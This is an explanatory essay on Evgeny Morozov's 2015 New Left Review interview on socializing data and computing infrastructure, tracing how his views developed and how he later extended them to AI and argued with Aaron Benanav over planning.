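# Evgeny Morozov's "Socialize the Data Centres!" (2015) and the case for public ownership of data and computing

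## What is "Socialize the Data Centres!" and how did Morozov come to its position?

"Socialize the Data Centres!" is an interview with Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born writer on technology and politics, in the January–February 2015 issue of New Left Review, a London journal of the socialist left. Morozov argues that personal data should be taken out of the market, and that citizens, rather than a handful of US companies, should control the systems that depend on it. A data centre is a building full of servers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. To socialize something is to move it from private ownership to collective ownership by a state, a cooperative or a civic body.

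The phrase "data centres" appears only in the interview's title. Morozov talks about data, sensors, phones, search engines and "infrastructure" in general, but he doesn't explain how a government would acquire the servers, what they would cost or who would staff them. He does take a position on ownership, though only late in the conversation. About half of the text describes how he came to that position.

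*New Left Review* ran the interview in a series on new movements and thinkers of the left. Göran Therborn opened the series by asking which social forces might challenge capital in the coming decades, according to Mackey's (2014) summary in *New Left Review — Issue 85 out now*. Later contributors wrote about protests in Brazil and Turkey and about the American socialist magazine Jacobin. On 3 February 2015, Osborne (2015) announced the Morozov issue in *New Left Review> Issue 91 out now!* and billed the interview as a path from Belarus to "a radicalized view" of information infrastructure. A Spanish translation followed that spring, and it later opened Morozov's *El capitalismo digital y sus descontentos* (2018), a reader for a lecture at the Reina Sofía museum in Madrid.

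Morozov's position was misread early on. In October 2015, in *The Leviathan of Silicon Valley*, the Italian journalist Benedetto Vecchi suggested to Morozov that he wanted the state to own big data. Morozov answered that the owner "does not have to be the state", but that the state would have to pass a law to stop people and firms from treating data as a commodity. Citizens would then decide whether to run it as a public asset or as a commons, a resource that a community holds and governs under shared rules.

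### Advice to Washington

Morozov came to technology through democracy promotion. In the mid-2000s he worked for Transitions Online, a Prague organisation, funded mostly by American and European donors, that trained journalists and bloggers across the former Soviet Union. He believed that blogs and text messages had mobilised the protesters in Ukraine's Orange Revolution. By 2008 he no longer thought that these tools favoured activists over governments, which were hiring their own bloggers, watching activists online and knocking websites offline. He also thought that the grants spoiled the people who received them.

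*The Net Delusion* (2011), his first book, came out of that disappointment. *What Is Evgeny Morozov Trying to Prove* (2011), a review for the Internet Governance Project, sets out the book's two targets. "Cyber-utopianism" is a naive faith that online communication liberates people, together with a refusal to see its harms. "Internet-centrism" is the belief that the Internet has an inner logic that reshapes every society it enters, when societies more often shape the Internet. Morozov thought that US foreign policy rested on both, and that by making "Internet freedom" an official cause, Washington was prompting authoritarian governments to tighten their control.

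None of this dealt with ownership. Morozov told Robert Coalson of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that he had written *The Net Delusion* "mostly with policymakers in mind" and still wanted governments and foundations to promote democracy, but by better means. In a talk on the book at the Carnegie Council, he offered "cyber realism" as the better policy.

Reviewers of *The Net Delusion* found its critique stronger than the theory behind it. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2011) thought its criticism of Washington's assumptions was excellent but found Morozov's own theory, that the Internet may naturally suit dictators, flimsy. The Internet Governance Project reviewer complained that Morozov posed as both a hard-headed adviser to governments and a fierce critic of their hypocrisy. Morozov concedes much of this in New Left Review. He says he was twenty-five and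 thought he might end up in a Washington think-tank, so he wrote as if US officials needed warning of a trap they were setting for themselves. He adds that he had studied surveillance in Russia, China and Iran without paying attention to what the United States was doing.

Morozov's confession is slightly oversimplified. In early 2011 he was already telling Coalson about In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, and its investments in tools for monitoring social media. He also warned against studying the Internet apart from wider changes in capitalism, though he did not yet make much use of these observations.

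### Solutionism

His second book, *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), turned from foreign policy to Silicon Valley's plans for everyday life. In a passage reprinted by the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Morozov uses "solutionism" to name the ideology that recasts complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers, or as processes that the right algorithm can optimise. He is less concerned with whether the gadgets work than with the way solutionists take a problem as given and change it into a different one by the time they have solved it.

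Morozov uses education as his example. Online courses can deliver facts to hundreds of thousands of students who grade one another's work, and they produce graduates cheaply. But universities are supposed to train people to use facts and ideas, which requires contact with teachers. An administrator short of money will choose the cheap version anyway, and support for more demanding reform will fade. Morozov also thinks that much of what solutionists attack as inefficiency or ambiguity is useful, especially in politics.

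This is a critique of a habit of mind, and it has no fixed politics. Among its forerunners Morozov lists Jane Jacobs on the arrogance of urban planners and the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Some readers, he allows, might add Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that central planners can never know enough. In the New Left Review interview, by contrast, he says that a society outside neoliberalism will need "some kind of basic planning" of its information systems. (By neoliberalism he means the doctrine that markets and private firms should organise as much of social life as possible.)

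In early 2013, Morozov's remedy, so far as he had one, was regulation. That May, in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll pressed him on whether apps that help people stop smoking were really all alike. He replied that when such apps displaced laws on industry, they shared the fault of regulating citizens while leaving alone the framework in which citizens act.

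### From regulation to ownership

Morozov dates his change of mind to the summer and autumn of 2013, when he began to look at the trade in personal data. Once beds, cars and thermostats have sensors, a company can record and sell almost any moment of a person's life, and people learn to manage their data as a portfolio. In a July 2013 essay, excerpted in The Living Library's *Information Consumerism*, he borrowed Michel Foucault's phrase "entrepreneurs of the self" and compared the side effects of selling information to pollution.

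In *The Real Privacy Problem* (MIT Technology Review, October 2013), Morozov explained how some people's decisions to share data can harm others. A healthy person may gain by sharing fitness data with an insurer. Once enough others do the same, anyone who refuses seems to have something to hide and pays more. Giving people control over their own data does not prevent this, because the harm comes from other people's choices. Paying people for their data only gives them another reason to share it.

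Yet Morozov proposes nothing about ownership in the October essay. He asks readers to argue about data in public, boycott self-tracking and build software that provokes questions. In the 1960s engineers expected computing to become a utility, with a few large machines serving homes much as power stations do. In MIT Technology Review Morozov cites Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who foresaw this in 1967 and wanted the state to regulate it. In the New Left Review interview he tells a similar story but draws a different lesson. He argues that cloud companies have revived the vision but avoid the word "utility" because a utility might be publicly run. Processing capacity of this kind is now called compute, a word that mostly refers to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Morozov doesn't discuss compute in this sense in the interview, and he took up AI only later.

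Over five years, Morozov went from looking for better ways to regulate Google and Facebook to asking who should own and run the infrastructure and the data passing through it. The art platform e-flux, under the headline *Facebook turned Evgeny Morozov into a Marxist (sort of)*, put the change down to his alarm at the extent of data-mining. His own account has more to do with Europe. He realised that he could go on inventing better policies and that nobody in power would adopt them, "for structural reasons". Reducing dependence on American firms, or spending public money on infrastructure for citizens, went against what he took the European Union to stand for, and technology lobbyists dominated the debate in Brussels. Reading the history of European competition law also made him question his "social democratic complacency".

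This argument for ownership is incomplete. If Europe is too neoliberal to regulate Google firmly, it is unlikely to socialize the company's data, and Morozov admits that the political will is missing. He therefore also needs to claim that regulation would not address the real problem even if governments tried it. He says that regulating Google means, in practice, making it pay more tax, which leaves it as the default supplier of systems for health, education and much else. This is a narrow view of regulation, since a law against selling personal data, which he favours, is also regulation.

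His view of data had also changed, though he does not remark on it. In October 2013 he had written that the more people reveal about themselves, the denser the "invisible barbed wire" around their lives becomes. He blamed no single company or agency, and traced the wire to modern capitalism, bureaucratic government and risk management, all sped up by automated data processing. In the interview he sees "huge positive potential" in gathering more data under the right institutions. He imagines public transport that tracks everyone's location and predicts where to pick people up, a scheme he would have questioned in *To Save Everything, Click Here*. Morozov implies that ownership makes the difference, so his case for socializing data depends on ownership resolving the worries about technocracy he had raised a year before.

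### The quarrel with Snowden's programme

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents that revealed the scale of the agency's surveillance. Much of the debate that followed was about protecting civil liberties through stricter courts, more oversight and stronger encryption. Morozov admires what Snowden did but thinks these reforms are too limited. He says in New Left Review that Snowden is basically content with Silicon Valley as long as firms with poor security disappear and the NSA gets tighter supervision. Morozov thinks the advance of capital into everyday life through technology companies probably matters more than the NSA's intrusions.

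He also thinks the two are connected. Google collects searches, email and readings from household devices in one place, he told Vecchi, so the NSA doesn't have to combine scattered records itself. Advertising pays for these services, and he thinks a system funded that way will never be fully secure, whereas a public one could encrypt everything. Restricting the NSA, he argues, would also leave other agencies wanting as much data as before. His example in MIT Technology Review is the Italian *redditometro*, a tool that compares people's spending with their declared income to find tax cheats.

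Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior official in the US Justice Department, wrote an early reply to Morozov. *Morosov on the Significance of Snowden* (Goldsmith, 2013) discussed a Financial Times article in which Morozov had warned that the surveillance debate would fade into obscurity unless it addressed capitalism. Goldsmith agreed that people were increasingly exchanging personal information, rather than money, for many services, and that these disclosures made state surveillance easier. But he doubted that big data only benefited states, since the same technologies also help people who threaten them. He also noted that Morozov had not offered a proposal.

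By the time of the interview, Morozov had a proposal under which citizens would own their data and nobody could sell it. But it needs much of Snowden's programme to work, because a public service that tracks everyone's location would tempt any intelligence agency. Morozov therefore wants the service to be free of such monitoring, with "a strong legal system" behind every request for data, though he also worries that too much legalism could corrode the arrangement. He argues persuasively that legal limits on the NSA are not enough, but he has not shown that they can be postponed.

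### Europe in 2014

Meanwhile, European politicians were also attacking Google. On 27 November 2014 the European Parliament passed its *Digital single market* resolution (2014) by 384 votes to 174, according to Telecompaper's *EU parliament backs resolution on Google break-up* (2014). Without naming Google, members asked the European Commission, which had been investigating the company for four years, to consider separating search engines from their owners' other businesses. Deutsche Welle's *EU parliament votes for break-up of Google* (2014) called the vote largely symbolic. But French and German ministers supported its aims, and two committees of the US Congress questioned Europe's commitment to open markets, according to European Sources Online's *MEPs to vote on plans to separate internet search engines*.

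Morozov thought older kinds of capital were defending themselves against a newer one, with German industry afraid for its cars and the big publishers afraid for their business. Telecompaper also reported pressure on the Commission from the media and publishing sectors, which confirms that publishers were involved. Whether a break-up would work is a separate question from these motives, and Morozov addresses it with an economic argument.

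Google and Facebook are platforms, digital services through which other people and firms must deal with one another. Morozov says that in poor countries Facebook made deals with mobile operators so that users could reach it for free but paid for everything else online. Anyone offering lessons to African students would then do best to use Facebook, which would learn what each student studied. Platforms also benefit from a network effect, which means that the service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Five social networks with twenty million members each are worth less to their users than one that includes everybody, and a search engine improves with every search. Morozov concludes that these businesses seem to be natural monopolies, meaning that one supplier can serve the market more cheaply or better than several can.

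If Morozov is right, breaking up Google would give people worse services. Funding a "European Google" would fail too, because a rival with a better algorithm would still lack the user data. That leaves one large provider, or one federation of providers, and the question of who should own it. Governments have usually either regulated the private companies that run natural monopolies, such as water supply, or taken the service into public ownership. Morozov had given up on regulation, which left public ownership.

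Morozov had no political party to promote the idea. John Summers, who edited him at *The Baffler*, calls him "a kind of political intellectual without a party" in Michael Meyer's *Evgeny vs. the Internet*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review. In the interview, Morozov wonders what might happen if Syriza and Podemos, the new anti-austerity parties of Greece and Spain, won elections "next year", which dates the conversation to 2014. Syriza won on 25 January 2015, just as the issue was coming out. By October he was telling Vecchi that he did not expect Europe to adopt his programme any time soon. He thought a few cities might use data about people's movements to improve public transport, and he looked to Latin American governments for action on a national scale.

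## How would taking data out of the market work, and does the argument hold?

Morozov bases his case for a single provider partly on network effects. In New Left Review he adds that a company that tracks one part of a person's life can serve that person better if it also tracks the other parts. Google sees searches, email and location together, so it predicts what people want more accurately than a company that sees only one of them. He concludes that users would be better off with one information service than with two hundred. The same logic explains how a leader in search can move into thermostats, cars and health, since it already has records that its new competitors lack.

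He then claims that powerful technology companies get their advantage mainly from data, not from algorithms. Most of his conclusions depend on this claim. If he is right, neither a European Google nor a higher tax bill would weaken Google's dominance. Splitting search from email and maps would separate the records that make each service good. The remaining remedy is to change the legal status of data "so that no company can own them".

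He supports the claim with examples rather than measurements. In a later Guardian column, *Data populists must seize our information*, Morozov (2016) compared data with oil. He wrote that oil doesn't improve when a company stores more of it, but a larger stock of data gives better insights, and that ten thousand start-ups each holding a sliver of Google's data would never build a self-driving car. He doesn't ask how quickly the benefit of more data shrinks. If a search engine learns most of what it needs from its first hundred million users, several search engines could compete. His argument is also weaker because, as he says himself, Google has a phone operating system, a browser and some broadband infrastructure, which would still favour it if every rival had the same data. Computing capacity, which he leaves out, may by now matter more than either the data or these other assets.

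### Three options, or four

Morozov sees only three ways forward. Google and Facebook can go on collecting everything, on the grounds that they make the best predictions. Citizens can own their data and sell it. Or, as Morozov prefers, citizens can own their data without being allowed to sell it, which would let them plan more of their lives together.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer, argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that companies should pay people for the data they supply. Lucas's *Xanadu as Phalanstery* describes the book as partly satire and partly a plan to save capitalism and its middle class. In the interview, Morozov says that Lanier's model would drive people to obsess over the market value of their thoughts and emotions and leave them worse off than they are now.

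Morozov had been fairer to the idea of a data market in 2013, when he conceded in MIT Technology Review that it could strengthen privacy, since people who want a good price for their data have a reason to keep it scarce. He traced the idea to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who in 1999 imagined an "electronic butler", a program that would know its owner's preferences and bargain with each website over what to reveal. Morozov pictured a phone app that repriced its owner's data all day. A jeweller, for example, might pay more to learn a spouse's birthday while the owner was walking past the shop. Morozov disliked that the software would remove the moral choice from sharing data. He wanted people to think first about others who might pay more for insurance as a result.

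His prediction that payment would spoil people's character is only a guess. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen offers more practical reasons to doubt that payment would work. One person's data is worth almost nothing by itself, so scattered sellers have little bargaining power against a few large buyers. The pressure to sell falls hardest on people who need the money. Sellers also can't foresee how their data will be used. Someone who tagged friends in online photos in 2009 could not have known that, ten years later, companies working for the police would use those tags for facial recognition.

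A chapter in *After the Digital Tornado* (2020) offers another option. It starts from much the same diagnosis as Morozov's, that ordinary antitrust remedies work badly because more data produces better machine-learning models. But it proposes a "progressive data-sharing mandate", under which regulators would make dominant platforms open their data to competitors. That would weaken the monopolies without changing who owns anything. Morozov could answer that it would put intimate records into more companies' hands and leave all of those companies free to trade the records. I find no fault with that answer, but it is an objection to commerce in personal data and has little to do with monopoly. His proposal therefore needs two arguments, because the economics supports pooling data but only his dislike of commodification supports a ban on selling it.

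### What a licensed firm would see

Morozov wants the state to pass and enforce a ban on selling data but otherwise to do as little as possible. He rejects both a "Stasi-like operation" and a centrally run repository. Citizens would own the data and share it at various levels, such as the neighbourhood or the city. Companies would pay a licence fee to use it and would see only "attributes of the information, not the entirety of it".

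Morozov gave a fuller version to a Social Democratic cultural forum in Berlin in December 2014. *Digital Technologies And The Future Of Data Capitalism* (Morozov, 2015) proposes dividing Google into basic and advanced services, instead of separating search from maps. Simple search and email would be free, as part of public infrastructure. Companies that licensed the data could sell extras, including features that perhaps one user in twenty wants. In return for the free services, cities and utilities could use some of the anonymised data. This is close to Google's exchange of free services for data, which Morozov calls "a shame", although a city would presumably use the data for different ends.

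The licence fee also means data wouldn't leave the market "completely", the word he uses in the interview. Nobody could buy a person's records, but companies would still pay for access, and somebody would have to set the price.

The two versions differ over how much data a company would see. In Berlin, Morozov promised that start-ups could draw on as much data about their customers as Google and Facebook do now, but in the interview they would get only attributes. If predictions are good because they combine everything, a firm with a few attributes will make worse ones. Running the calculations inside the public pool and giving firms only the results could solve this, but then somebody would have to operate the computers.

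Morozov's main example is public transport that adjusts to where people are. Trains now run to a fixed timetable and sometimes run empty, and he argues that better predictions would cut costs and pollution. The Berlin speech describes a bus that follows a new route each day according to what residents need, and Morozov says that Seoul and Helsinki were already trying such services. Without the data, a community cannot organise such a service, and residents are left with Uber, which treats each passenger as a separate customer.

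Morozov doesn't say which attributes a bus company would get. The table is an invented example of a town that licenses its data to a private operator.

| The operator would receive | The operator would not receive |
|---|---|
| The number of people likely to leave each neighbourhood in each quarter of an hour | Any resident's name, phone number or account |
| The neighbourhoods they are likely to travel to | Any one person's movements over a day or a week |
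| The share of passengers who need space for a wheelchair | Medical records |
| A pick-up point when someone orders a ride | The right to sell the data or keep it after the licence ends |

Even this short list can identify people. If only one person leaves a hamlet at four in the morning, a count of one describes that person. The town could hide every count below ten, but that would leave little data for running the night bus. A bus that stops at a particular door for a particular passenger is a difficult case for Morozov's claim to his Berlin audience that "full personalization and anonymity" can go together.

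### Where are the data centres?

The terms "socialize" and "data centres" appear only in the title. The Spanish version, which opens Morozov's Madrid reader, has seven footnotes that give details of books, define terms such as "exploit" and "hacker", and refer readers to Lucas on Lanier, but they don't explain the title. The Italian daily il manifesto read the interview as a proposal to expropriate big data, which is closer to the text than the title is.

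Morozov comes closest to the subject in his history of the 1960s computer utility. Engineers at MIT and elsewhere were imagining homes without their own processors, while IBM and its rivals were selling mainframes mostly to big business. In the 1970s Apple, with help from countercultural publications such as the *Whole Earth Catalog*, persuaded people that a computer was a creative tool an individual could own. Morozov tells the story to show that personal computing took a lot of persuasion, but he does not propose a public utility himself.

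Elsewhere he does question who should own "both the infrastructure and the data running through it". But when he explains what he means by infrastructure, he lists sensors and mobile phones. Near the end, the interviewer asks about concentrations of "computing power and data", and Morozov replies that the real issue is what people use the technology for.

This leaves the argument incomplete. In Berlin he said that whoever controls the best sensors will eventually control the profiles built from their data. A law on data would leave Google in charge of the phones that collect it and the servers that process it, so by his own reasoning the public needs some control over the equipment too. Socializing the data centres, as the title proposes, would address this, but he never develops the idea. New Left Review has since treated the interview as a text about buildings, directing readers to it at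 the end of a web post on data-centre architecture and a quantum-computing park.

### Who would be in charge?

The interview mentions a licence fee but not who would collect it. In the 2016 column, Morozov wrote that Amazon should pay the public for using AI built with the public's data. By 2017 he was proposing that a national or European data fund, owned jointly by all citizens, take a share of companies' profits. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes that passage in *The latest solution to digital data*, a post critical of him. In *After the Facebook scandal*, Morozov (2018) gives state institutions, from national governments to town halls, the job of managing access to data. They would sort data into pools with "differentiated access conditions" and find money for projects that promise social benefits but little profit.

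These answers are workable, but they bring back much of the state that he wanted to keep out. They also create a conflict of interest, because a fund that depends on a share of companies' profits has a reason to license data generously, even when the people the data describes would prefer it to refuse.

Morozov's wish to prevent centralization is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He says that users want "just one" provider, but later says that planning by communities, neighbourhoods and cities is the only way to avoid centralization. These claims are compatible if many organisations build services on one shared pool of data. He seems to intend this, since he hopes for smaller firms offering search and email, and for some competition among search engines. He also suggests a federation of public services as an alternative to a private giant. But the members of a federation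 would have to share nearly all their data to match Google's predictions. His remark about ten thousand start-ups applies equally to ten thousand town halls, and if the town halls pool their records, whoever runs the pool has a great deal of power.

That power raises the question of how to protect people from the state. A ban on sales would help by stopping government agencies from buying personal data. Viljoen describes how US immigration officers bought access to people's movements from Venntel, a data broker, when they might have needed a warrant to get the same records from phone or app companies. But a government could still get records from a public pool if it could order the pool's managers to hand them over. Morozov himself warns that governments use centralised data to find immigrants to deport.

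Morozov recalls that in the late 1960s Congress debated a plan to merge the records of federal agencies into one database that every agency and university could use. Supporters said it might help to cure cancer, but privacy concerns ended the plan. He tells the story to show that excitement about big data is old, but it also counts against his argument, because a plan to pool data for public purposes failed over privacy, a question he leaves open. Paul Baran, whose 1967 essay on computer utilities Morozov admires, had warned that engineers would find it difficult to add safeguards to complex systems later.

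Morozov relies on the legal system to vet requests for data, which is awkward because he dismisses Snowden's reforms as more layers of checks and balances. His worry about too much legalism needn't rule out this safeguard, though. Having a judge review each police request for someone's movements wouldn't slow the bus service, but holding a hearing over every new use of passenger counts might. Morozov could have kept strict procedures for police requests and lighter rules for passenger counts. Because he doesn't draw this distinction, an official who found the safeguards inconvenient could cite his worry about legalism as a reason to drop them.

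### Data about other people

Viljoen's main objection is to ownership itself. She argues that companies collect data largely to learn how people resemble one another, and then apply what they learn to people who never supplied any. In one of her examples, a company called TattooView AI collects images of tattoos. The authorities use data it took from a man called Adam to classify another man, Ben, as a suspected gang member and detain him. Neither paying Adam for his data nor giving him a fundamental right to control it helps Ben. Viljoen calls the link between Adam and the company vertical and the link between Adam and Ben horizontal, and she thinks both property rights and individual privacy rights overlook the horizontal one.

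How much this weakens Morozov's argument depends on what he means by citizens owning data. In Berlin he said that "my every click" should "accrue to me, the citizen". Taken literally, that is an individual right, and a ban on sales would stop Adam from profiting but wouldn't protect Ben. The rule that firms see only attributes wouldn't protect Ben either, because a company sorts people using a statistical link between a trait and an outcome, which it can learn without anybody's name. An insurer with a licence for anonymous driving patterns could still raise premiums across a whole district.

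Morozov's best reply is that citizens would own the data together. He wants to ban sales to make communal planning possible, and by 2016 he was writing that data "should belong to all of us". He had also noticed the horizontal problem well before Viljoen. In the 2013 essay excerpted by The Living Library, he wrote that safe drivers who install sensors to get cheaper insurance affect worse drivers too. In MIT Technology Review, he took up the argument of Spiros Simitis, a German data protection commissioner, that privacy law would make no progress as long as it treated privacy as an individual's right to decide who sees which data. On this reading, a community could forbid the police to use tattoo data even if Adam was happy to sell it.

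This brings him close to Viljoen's own position, which she explains with an example about water. A company, Watercorp, and a public authority, Waterorg, both record every household's tap use. Watercorp might sell what it learns to advertisers and insurers. Waterorg wants to use the data to share out water fairly in a drought, when the poorest districts are most at risk. Cate, a resident, objects to Waterorg's plan. Withholding her data won't help her, because the authority can infer her habits from similar households, and if many people withhold theirs, the plan may fail the districts that need it most. Viljoen concludes that Waterorg may even make collection compulsory, as long as residents have a real say in its purposes and conditions.

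Morozov's buses raise the same problem. He says he wouldn't want to oblige everyone to wear an electronic bracelet. But if people can opt out, the buses will serve those who stay in, and someone without a smartphone may wait at a stop the buses no longer visit. If people can't opt out, they need enough say to justify compelling them. Collective ownership therefore needs a public body that can hear Cate and Ben and turn down a licence on their behalf. Morozov suggests that the left's idea of the commons "probably has something to contribute", but he doesn't say who would belong to this commons, how its members would vote or what would happen to those they outvoted.

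## How did Morozov change the proposal when he turned to AI?

In 2015 Morozov left open how a community would make decisions with the data it owned. He returned to the problem in "Digital Socialism?", a 2019 essay in New Left Review that drew on the socialist calculation debate. From the 1920s, economists in this debate argued over whether a planned economy could use its resources sensibly without market prices. Hayek opposed the planners, arguing that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people.

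Morozov answered that technology companies already gather a great deal of this knowledge without prices. A search company, for example, learns what people want from what they type and click. He used the term "feedback infrastructure" for the systems that collect such signals and use them to coordinate activity. In 2015 he had wanted citizens to own the data, but now he wanted them to control everything that produces the data and acts on it. That includes the servers, so the new proposal is closer to the 2015 interview's title.

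The 2015 proposal already included a small feedback infrastructure in its rerouted buses, but licensed firms would still have sold services on top of the public pool. By 2019 Morozov was looking for ways to coordinate without a market. He praised a scheme by the economist Daniel Saros in which people register their needs in an online catalogue and producers use the entries to decide what to make. Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, later criticised the scheme in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published by The Ideas Letter. He objects that it resets everyone's preferences at each cycle and has no theory of investment, and adds that Saros soon abandoned it. A theory of investment matters for data centres because somebody has to commit the money before anyone knows how much people will use them.

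In a 2020 essay for Eurozine, Morozov asked social democrats to build different infrastructures as well as regulate the existing ones. This was softer than his position in 2015, when he had treated regulation as a dead end. By his own account in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* (2026), he was also losing interest in the calculation debate. He had once believed that the left could win it with better planning tools, which he calls a "socialism-as-superior-spreadsheet fantasy". By 2020, he writes, he had decided that the left's real weakness was that it couldn't explain how institutions help people develop new abilities.

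### Cybersyn and the search for a different AI

Morozov began his criticism of AI in The New York Times in 2023 by attacking the ideology of "AGI-ism", the belief that companies should race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He argued that the pursuit of AGI favours private over public provision, because its supporters assume that firms outperform public bodies and that efficiency matters more than social aims. The essay extends his criticism of solutionism to the question of who should provide services.

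Morozov tried to describe an alternative in *The AI We Deserve* (2024), a Boston Review essay with replies from the musician Brian Eno, the computer scientist Terry Winograd and others. In his account, Cold War funders wanted machines that would reach fixed goals efficiently. He contrasts them with the psychiatrist Warren Brodey and his colleagues at a small Boston laboratory in the late 1960s, who wanted technology to help people discover new goals.

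Brodey's laboratory had a wealthy backer and no public role. Morozov looks to Chile for an example of a government that tried to build computing for its own purposes. Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's socialist government worked with the British management theorist Stafford Beer on Project Cybersyn. Nationalised factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software checked them for anything unusual. Beer designed the system to warn a factory first, so that it could fix the problem, and to alert higher officials only if the problem continued. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

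Morozov's 2015 proposal lacked a rule like Beer's order of warnings, which set who saw what and when. The precedent is limited, though, because Cybersyn tracked factory output, and a town that tracks its residents' movements has much more sensitive records to protect. Cybersyn also needed far less computing power than a modern AI model. Morozov says technological autonomy drew him to the Latin American projects of that period. This was a concern of dependency theory, which explains some countries' poverty partly by their reliance on richer ones.

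Benanav objects to relying on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback on which Beer drew. A cybernetic system detects and corrects departures from its goals, but those goals come from outside, so the theory can't explain how a society changes them. Morozov replies that Beer wanted systems "capable of adapting smoothly to unpredicted change", and that other cyberneticians studied processes that amplify deviations instead of correcting them. This answers the charge that cybernetics is only about stability, but it doesn't explain how citizens would settle on new goals, which is the political part of Benanav's objection.

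### Changing the owner and keeping the machine

Morozov's fullest statement on AI and ownership is *Socialism After AI*, which The Ideas Letter published in 2025 and the Latin American journal Nueva Sociedad reprinted in August 2026 as *El socialismo después de la IA*. He writes that socialists respond to AI with familiar remedies: regulating the platforms, taxing the profits, nationalising the leading firms, and connecting the models to a planning system. He thinks all of these treat technology as neutral equipment that better owners could use for better goals.

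He knows that some critics close to socialism have rejected this view. The historian David Noble, for example, showed that factory automation could have developed in several ways, and that employers chose those that moved knowledge from the shop floor to management, even when this made production somewhat less efficient. Morozov complains that such findings lead to proposals for reorganising workplaces or consulting more people about technical decisions, but that socialists go back to treating machines as tools when they design a whole economy.

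Companies train large language models on text they scrape cheaply from the web, tune them to sound plausible and charge for access. They chose a conversational interface to encourage certain kinds of use and attachment, and their safety rules reflect a particular idea of what is polite or risky to say. Morozov describes the prevailing idea of AI as "closed, general‑purpose models in distant data centers, accessed through chat", which he sees as a series of capitalist choices about scale, ownership, secrecy and dependence. If a government took over one of those data centres and kept selling the same chatbot, it would reverse only the choice about ownership.

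Much of this applies to Morozov's own proposals from ten years earlier. In his Berlin speech he wanted to make simple search and email free public services without redesigning them. The rerouted buses were a partial exception, since they would have been a new kind of service. His explanation of Google's power has also changed. In 2015 he attributed it mainly to data, but in The Ideas Letter he stresses American control over communications networks, the political campaign to liberalise the internet and a security order that routed the world's traffic through US systems. If that's right, a law on data would remove only part of Google's advantage.

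His main opponent in the essay is Benanav, who had set out a plan for a post-capitalist economy in two New Left Review articles. People would receive credits for their own consumption. Firms would trade in a separate currency of points, which they couldn't turn into personal income or save to finance expansion. Money for large projects would come from Investment Boards, whose elected members would represent workers, consumers, the wider society and technical experts. The boards would weigh several aims, such as efficiency, ecology, care and free time, using a public statistical system called the Data Matrix. A publicly funded Free Sector would give artists, associations and political movements room to develop new values.

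Morozov calls the plan unusually detailed but thinks it still separates the people who decide from the machines that carry out decisions. He imagines a board that requires AI to be fair by agreed measures, protect privacy, save energy and promote well-being. He argues that the result would be "woke AI by democratic mandate", and that users would still feel that somebody had designed it without consulting them. He compares it to companies' clumsy attempts to hard-code diversity into image generators. People mocked those attempts, although few objected to the aim.

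Morozov's more general argument is that people would have to judge AI by their values, but using AI changes those values. Nobody voted on what authorship, teaching or intimacy should mean once machines could imitate human prose, and people are working it out as they use the products. He concludes that no assembly can set terms for the technology from outside it, however good its procedures are.

The observation is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Benanav points out that having a child or moving to another country also changes what a person wants, and people still have to choose whether to do these things. The best response to changing values is to make decisions easy to revise, and an elected board can revise its decisions. As an alternative, Morozov imagines a city that maintains open models trained on public documents and local knowledge, for use in schools, clinics and housing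 offices "under rules set by residents". Those residents will have been using AI too, and they will need a procedure for agreeing on the rules.

His other example is a network of artists and archivists who build models for endangered languages and regional cultures from material their communities care about. He wants many such municipal, cooperative and movement-run projects alongside the large companies, with enough money to try an arrangement, use it for a while and then change or drop it. He would judge them by what they enable people to do. He would rate a tool highly if it let teachers and students work in their own dialect and examine history from their own perspective, and poorly if it turned people into passive consumers of machine-made filler, however efficient it was.

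Morozov's later argument considerably qualifies the 2015 slogan. It ends by rejecting the question of whether socialism can socialize AI while "keeping its underlying machinery intact". He still considers ownership important, since he wants socialism to concern itself "not only with who owns the machines" but also with what they let people become. A city that rents a closed model, for example, can't retrain it on its own documents, and the supplier can change or withdraw it. In 2015 he discussed collective ownership as though it would achieve most of what he wanted, but by 2025 he treated it as a condition for experiments whose results he didn't claim to know.

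### Who would get the chips?

Benanav responded by asking how resources would be allocated. A small group can try out an existing AI tool cheaply, but a municipal system that serves schools, clinics and housing offices needs large stores of data, specialised staff and a lot of compute and energy. It competes for these with other AI projects and with urgent work such as replacing fossil fuels. Somebody has to decide who gets what, and Morozov doesn't say who or how.

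He gives the example of a school that experiments with AI from its ordinary budget, without asking anyone's permission. The district then proposes an application fitted to its curriculum, with the hardware and staff to run it in every school. If that costs 20 to 30 million points and the education sector has 100 million to invest that year, the project would use up to 30% of that budget and other plans would have to wait. An Investment Board would make the choice in public. Benanav says that under capitalism, profit, lobbying or an official's decision settles such choices with much less argument.

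Benanav also thinks that scattered projects won't add up to a new infrastructure unless someone coordinates them. If ten of Morozov's cities each bought their own chips, for example, many of the chips would sit idle at night. A shared data centre would waste less, but its managers would have to ration time on it. The town halls and the pool of data raised the same difficulty, but it is harder with computing because a chip can do only so much work in an hour, while any number of people can use a copy of the same data.

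Some of Benanav's case against AI itself is out of date. He wrote that companies kept announcing but not delivering AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves, and that AI lacked the rapid fall in costs seen in solar power and batteries. Agents now complete long programming jobs, and the price of a given level of performance has dropped very quickly. His argument about allocation still holds, because cheaper AI lets a city do more with its budget but also increases demand, and running it still takes electricity.

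In a long and often mocking reply, Morozov denies that he set local experiments against collective control, and quotes his own call to "institutionalize" the capacity for experiment "at scale, with real resources". The quotation is accurate, and Benanav did make him sound more hostile to institutions than he was. But Benanav was asking about those "real resources", and Morozov doesn't name a body to allocate them or a rule for choosing between the city and the archivists.

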